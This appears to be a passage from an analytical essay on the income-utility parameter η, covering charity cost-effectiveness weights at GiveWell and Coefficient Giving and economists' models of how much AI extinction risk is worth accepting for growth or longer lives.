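Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, uses a different unit, the benefit of giving $1 to someone with an income of $50,000. It also assumes log utility. Raising a hundred people's incomes by 1% each adds up to one natural-log unit, which is worth $50,000 on this scale wherever those people live. A doubling is 0.69 of a log unit, or about $34,700. GiveWell's benchmark of 0.003 doublings per dollar therefore equals about 104 units of benefit per dollar, which is the 100x multiplier in another form.

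In 2021 Open Philanthropy raised its value for a year of healthy life from $50,000 to $100,000, the equivalent of two log units of income. It set its bar for new grants near 1,000x, meaning a programme has to save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. Estimates of the value of a year of life vary widely. Studies of how people trade income against the risk of death imply 2.5 to 4 log units in rich countries, but estimates elsewhere range from 0.6 in rural Bangladesh to 7 in one Chinese study. IDinsight's 2019 survey suggested 2.1 to 3.8. Open Philanthropy chose 2 partly to stay near GiveWell's figure, which it put at 1.6, so the similarity between the two organisations' weights is not independent support for either.

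Coefficient Giving appears to have kept this valuation after changing its name. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) mentions placing 25% more weight on health, relative to income, than GiveWell does. GiveWell values a healthy year at 2.3 doublings, or about 1.6 log units, and 25% more than that is about 2.

The bar has risen to about 2,000x, which Coefficient Giving equated in December 2025 with 9 times GiveWell's benchmark. Under log utility alone, 9 times the benchmark would be about 940x. The extra weight on health raises this to about 1,100x, and a "fudge factor" of 1.6 raises it to nearly 1,800x. Coefficient Giving applies the fudge factor because GiveWell's researchers are more sceptical about uncertain bets such as policy work. When researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates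 were roughly three times GiveWell's. So differences in how the two organisations judge evidence can matter more than the difference in their moral weights.

Coefficient Giving expected its bar and GiveWell's to be about equal in 2026. At the same conversion rate, GiveWell's present bar of 6 would be only about 1,300x, so either the bars have diverged or the conversion rate has changed.

### One η for places, another for years

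All these calculations use η = 1. GiveWell and Founders Pledge use a higher η to compare years, and they include it in their discount rate, which reduces the value of a future doubling by 4% a year. The rate is the sum of 1.4% for uncertainty about whether the benefit will arrive, 1.7% because recipients will be richer by then, and 0.9% for non-monetary benefits, such as better nutrition, that build up over time.

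If consumption grows at 3% a year, the value of doubling it falls by (η − 1) × 3% each year. Setting this equal to 1.7% gives η = 1.57. GiveWell's spreadsheet used 1.59, and the difference comes from rounding and a calculation error that *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* identified. If the 0.9% also reflects the lower value of doublings at higher incomes, the total is 2.6% and η is 1.87.

In *We should value income doublings equally across time and place* (Founders Pledge, 2024), Nico adopts the higher value but is unsure about the 0.9%. The doubt is justified, because James Snowden told Rethink Priorities that the number had started at 1.9%, that he had wanted to cut it to zero, and that halving it was a kind of compromise. The value of 1.57 is better supported, since GiveWell chose the 1.7% with a specific η in mind.

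Either value would change the comparisons between people. If one person consumed 100 times as much as another, a dollar would be worth about 1,400 times as much to the poorer person at η = 1.57, and about 5,500 times as much at η = 1.87. The next table uses Nico's figures for the differences between countries and sets the value of a doubling in Malawi today at 100%.

| Value of a doubling | Current mixture | η = 1 everywhere | η = 1.87 everywhere |
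|---|---|---|---|
| In Malawi, 40 years from now | 21% | 57% | 21% |
| In Kenya today | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| In the United States today | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |

Using η = 1 everywhere would lower the discount rate to 1.4% and favour programmes whose benefits last for decades. The rating of Unlimit Health, a deworming charity whose benefits come largely from higher earnings in adulthood, would rise from 12.1 to 23.2, while that of Bandhan's anti-poverty programme would rise by only about 20%. Using η = 1.87 everywhere would make location matter more. Unlimit Health's work in Madagascar would be 6.8 times as cost-effective as its work in Côte d'Ivoire, up from 2.3 times, and a doubling in the Indian state of Bihar would be worth 3.4 times as much as one in Andhra Pradesh.

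Karthik, who works at GiveWell but was giving a personal view, replied that the mixture is not consistently biased towards the rich, because in other examples it values the poorer person's doubling more. Nico agreed and softened the post's wording. Karthik also defended the mixture as a practical compromise, since log utility is convenient but overvalues growth at higher incomes, and the discount rate corrects for that. This defence works within a single programme but fails when the richer people are alive today in another country, because no discount then applies to them.

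Their longest disagreement was about health. Karthik valued a year of life by what the person would pay for it. If a year brings everyone the same well-being, that payment is proportional to c^η, so a higher η makes richer people's lives look more valuable. Nico replied that donors should compare well-being, not payments. Nico is right for donors, because each dollar is worth less to a richer person, which exactly offsets the larger payment. But η still affects the trade-off between health and income. If doubling a person's income is worth less the richer they are, 134 doublings can equal the value of a child's life at only one level of income, and someone has to choose that level.

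GiveWell's new benchmark makes $785 a year a natural choice for the consumption level at which a doubling counts as one unit. A doubling for someone who consumes $c a year would then count as (785 ÷ c)^(η−1) units. At η = 1.57, that is 1.29 units for a person on $500 and 0.52 for a person on $2,500, whether the second person lives in a richer country now or in the same country decades later. The discount rate would no longer need to allow for rising incomes. But GiveWell would need to know the consumption of every programme's recipients, even where it now needs only the percentage gain. GiveWell describes the available figures as generally outdated and sometimes contradictory in its report on GiveDirectly.

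## Weighing growth from AI against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Jones applies an exchange rate between life and consumption, like GiveWell's. Extinction would destroy the well-being that people already have, while growth would only add consumption, whose value depends heavily on η.

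### How many years to use a dangerous technology

Jones supposes that AI speeds up research so much that consumption per person grows by g = 10% a year, five times the American rate of the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use the AI. If people survive, they keep their higher consumption forever. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Being dead has a utility of zero.

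One more year of AI costs a chance δ of losing u(c), the utility of being alive at consumption c. It brings extra consumption of g × c, and each unit of that is worth the marginal utility u′(c). Society should continue until the two are equal, which gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a typical American estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

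Since death counts as zero, Jones adds a constant to the isoelastic formula and sets it so that v = 6 today. Without the constant, the formula's negative values at η above 1 would make death look better than life. If c = 1 stands for present American consumption, the two main cases are:

- η = 1: u = 6 + ln c, and v = 6 + ln c
- η = 2: u = 7 − 1/c, and v = 7c − 1

If δ = 1%, then g/δ = 10. At η = 1, ln c has to rise from 0 to 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At η = 2, 7c − 1 reaches 10 when c is 11/7, an increase of 57%. That takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

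At δ = 2%, g/δ is only 5. The value of a year of life starts at 6, which is above that, so society should not use AI at all, whatever η is. This result depends on the starting value. The rich-country studies that Open Philanthropy reviewed imply 2.5 to 4. If the value starts at 4 and δ is still 2%, then under the same equations society should use AI for ten years at η = 1, with a total extinction risk of 18%, and for just under two years at η = 2, with a total risk of 3.6%.

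A lower yearly risk can raise the total risk worth taking, because it justifies using AI for longer. With Jones's value of 6 and η = 1, halving the yearly risk δ to 0.5% raises the total risk worth taking to 50%, and as δ approaches zero the total approaches 63%. At η = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%, however small δ is.

### The ceiling on well-being

The gap between the two cases comes from bounded utility. At η = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much consumption grows, so a gamble on growth risks 6 to gain at most 1. At η = 3, the limit is 6.5. At η = 1, there is no limit, and a 55-fold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to 10.

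Surveys of life satisfaction are of limited help here because almost everyone in them earns far less than $2.2 million a year, which is fifty-five times the average American's consumption. A donor can reasonably use η = 1 to compare people on $500 and $50,000 without believing that well-being follows the logarithm all the way to $2.2 million. Suppose that it followed the logarithm up to ten times present American consumption, or $400,000 a year, and then stopped rising. Surveys of people below that level would still point to η = 1, but even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 8.3. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's consumption should then refuse any risk of extinction above 28%.

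### A single gamble, with and without longer lives

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. After allowing for births, deaths and impatience, the model discounts future well-being at 2% a year.

When η = 2, total discounted utility would be 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 if everyone were at the ceiling forever. The shortfall from that ceiling is 1 ÷ (0.02 + growth rate), which is 25 with ordinary growth and about 8 with 10% growth. The totals are therefore 325 without AI, 342 with fast growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/342 = 4.9% for fast growth and up to 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for infinite consumption. The table gives Jones's results for the highest one-time risk worth accepting.

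| η | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At η = 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. Disliking the conclusion is a fair reason to doubt logarithmic utility at extreme consumption, but it is weak evidence about η at ordinary incomes.

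In the model, halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This has a large effect because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not have diminishing marginal utility. Lower mortality cuts the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of well-being a third more valuable. That alone would justify an extinction risk of 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%, whatever the value of η. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points at η = 2 or 3, so the results in those two rows are nearly the same once AI extends life.

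Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points in the case of infinite consumption with η = 2. If AI does not extend life, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

The 91% depends partly on Jones's assumption of a constant birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. This helps lower the discount rate from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much. In his example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both figures count the well-being of additional people as a benefit, which not everyone accepts.

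In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive and compares AI with risky surgery for a fatal illness. If AI raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase their expected lifespan at any risk of extinction below 97%. He then applies the isoelastic formula to years of healthy life instead of money, with an exponent of 0.26, and finds that somewhat longer delays become worthwhile.

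That exponent is too small to change much. If the two lifespans were certain, it would lower the 97% only to 93%. It also implies that people should bet their lives on doubling their remaining years whenever the chance of winning is above 60%. Bostrom says few people would accept such a bet at even odds, and many would surely refuse it at 60% too.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what people care about beyond their own well-being. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says explicitly that he considers only existing people and leaves the wider view to later work. But his high numbers depend heavily on that limit, so they are a poor guide for anyone who thinks future generations matter.

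### Where the cautious settings fail

Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to risk extinction for faster growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. At η = 1 and δ = 2%, an American on $40,000 should refuse AI altogether. Someone on $4,000 should favour 13 years of it, at a total extinction risk of 23%, if their consumption would also grow by 10% a year. These preferences cannot both be met, because extinction would kill both people.

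At higher values of η, the equations imply, implausibly, that poor people's lives have negative value. Jones does not report this result, but it follows directly from his formulas. At η = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is zero when c is 1/7. If c = 1 represents American consumption of $40,000, life has negative value below about $5,700 a year. At η = 3, the threshold is about $11,100.

GiveDirectly's cash recipients in Rwanda live on about $533 a year. At η = 2, the formula gives each of them a utility of −68. One such life would then be as bad as eleven American lives are good, and extinction would benefit these recipients. This conclusion is absurd, and it conflicts with the high value that poor people in Ghana and Kenya placed on survival in IDinsight's survey. The cautious settings therefore cannot be applied unchanged to the world's poor.

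Logarithmic utility (η = 1) fits both rich and poor better than η = 2, at which no single curve of this kind comes close to fitting both. At η = 1, life has positive value for someone living on more than about $99 a year, and a year of life for someone living on $533 a year is worth 1.7 years of consumption. GiveWell's own rough weights imply about 1.6.

Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because it raises the implied value of life far above the usual estimate. At η = 2, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals consumption divided by the threshold, minus one. If the threshold were $400 instead of $5,700, a year of an average American's life would be worth 99 years of consumption, or about $4 million, compared with the usual estimate of $250,000.

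This problem affects *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which finds far lower acceptable risks than Jones does. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable immediate extinction risk is 45% at η = 1, 0.28% at η = 1.5 and about 0.001% at η = 2. These results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which the paper sets the value of life to zero. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at η = 1.5, and about 47,000 at η = 2. The choice of that zero level affects the lowest figures as much as diminishing marginal utility does.

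### Whether extinction is like other risks

A single value of η may not describe how people give to others, spread consumption over time and take risks. Growiec and Prettner extend this doubt to extinction. They see no obvious reason why people's willingness to let consumption vary over time should determine how much extinction risk humanity accepts. For example, saving little for retirement does not show that someone is willing to risk human extinction. Growiec and Prettner therefore advise caution about their own results.

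Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a tenth of the population dying as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same 10% risk in both cases. Many people think the second is much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Taking that view would lower the acceptable risks. It would particularly weaken the results for longer lives, where Jones trades ordinary deaths against extinction one for one.

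His planner also decides for everyone, but in practice companies compete. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, companies race to build human-level AI even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Knowing the right η would not be enough to stop such a race.

### Safety and delay

Both of Jones's models assume that life without AI carries no risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study a world where existing technology is dangerous. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η is above 1. At η = 1 the yearly risk still falls,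 but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain.

A high η is thus a reason not to risk extinction for growth in Jones's models, but it makes growth a route to safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Their argument is strongest when governments respond sensibly and the danger lasts as long as the technology exists, as with nuclear war. It is weaker when the danger comes from the act of inventing something, which is how Jones models AI. For that kind of risk, they found in the 2024 version that faster growth can help or hurt.

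Society can also pay to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could halve it. Using η = 2 and ignoring future generations, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. When he varies the assumptions across 10 million simulations, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

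The exact value of η has little effect on this result. Repeating the baseline calculation gives about 18% of GDP at η = 1 and 14% at η = 3. Jones enters the value of life directly, as $10 million, and doesn't have to judge how good it would be to consume 55 times as much. The result depends mainly on how large the risk is and how well safety spending works, and there is little evidence on either.

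Delay is another option. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. In the main scenario, which uses a research group's judgments, not measurements, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. The delay cuts this to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, without converting one into the other.

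Someone choosing between those two paths does not need to know η, because no plausible value would justify accepting an extra 67 percentage points of risk to avoid losing the services. η does matter if abandoning AI is also an option. By Jones's figures for η = 2, an 8% risk is too high if AI brings only faster growth, but well within the acceptable limit if it also halves mortality.
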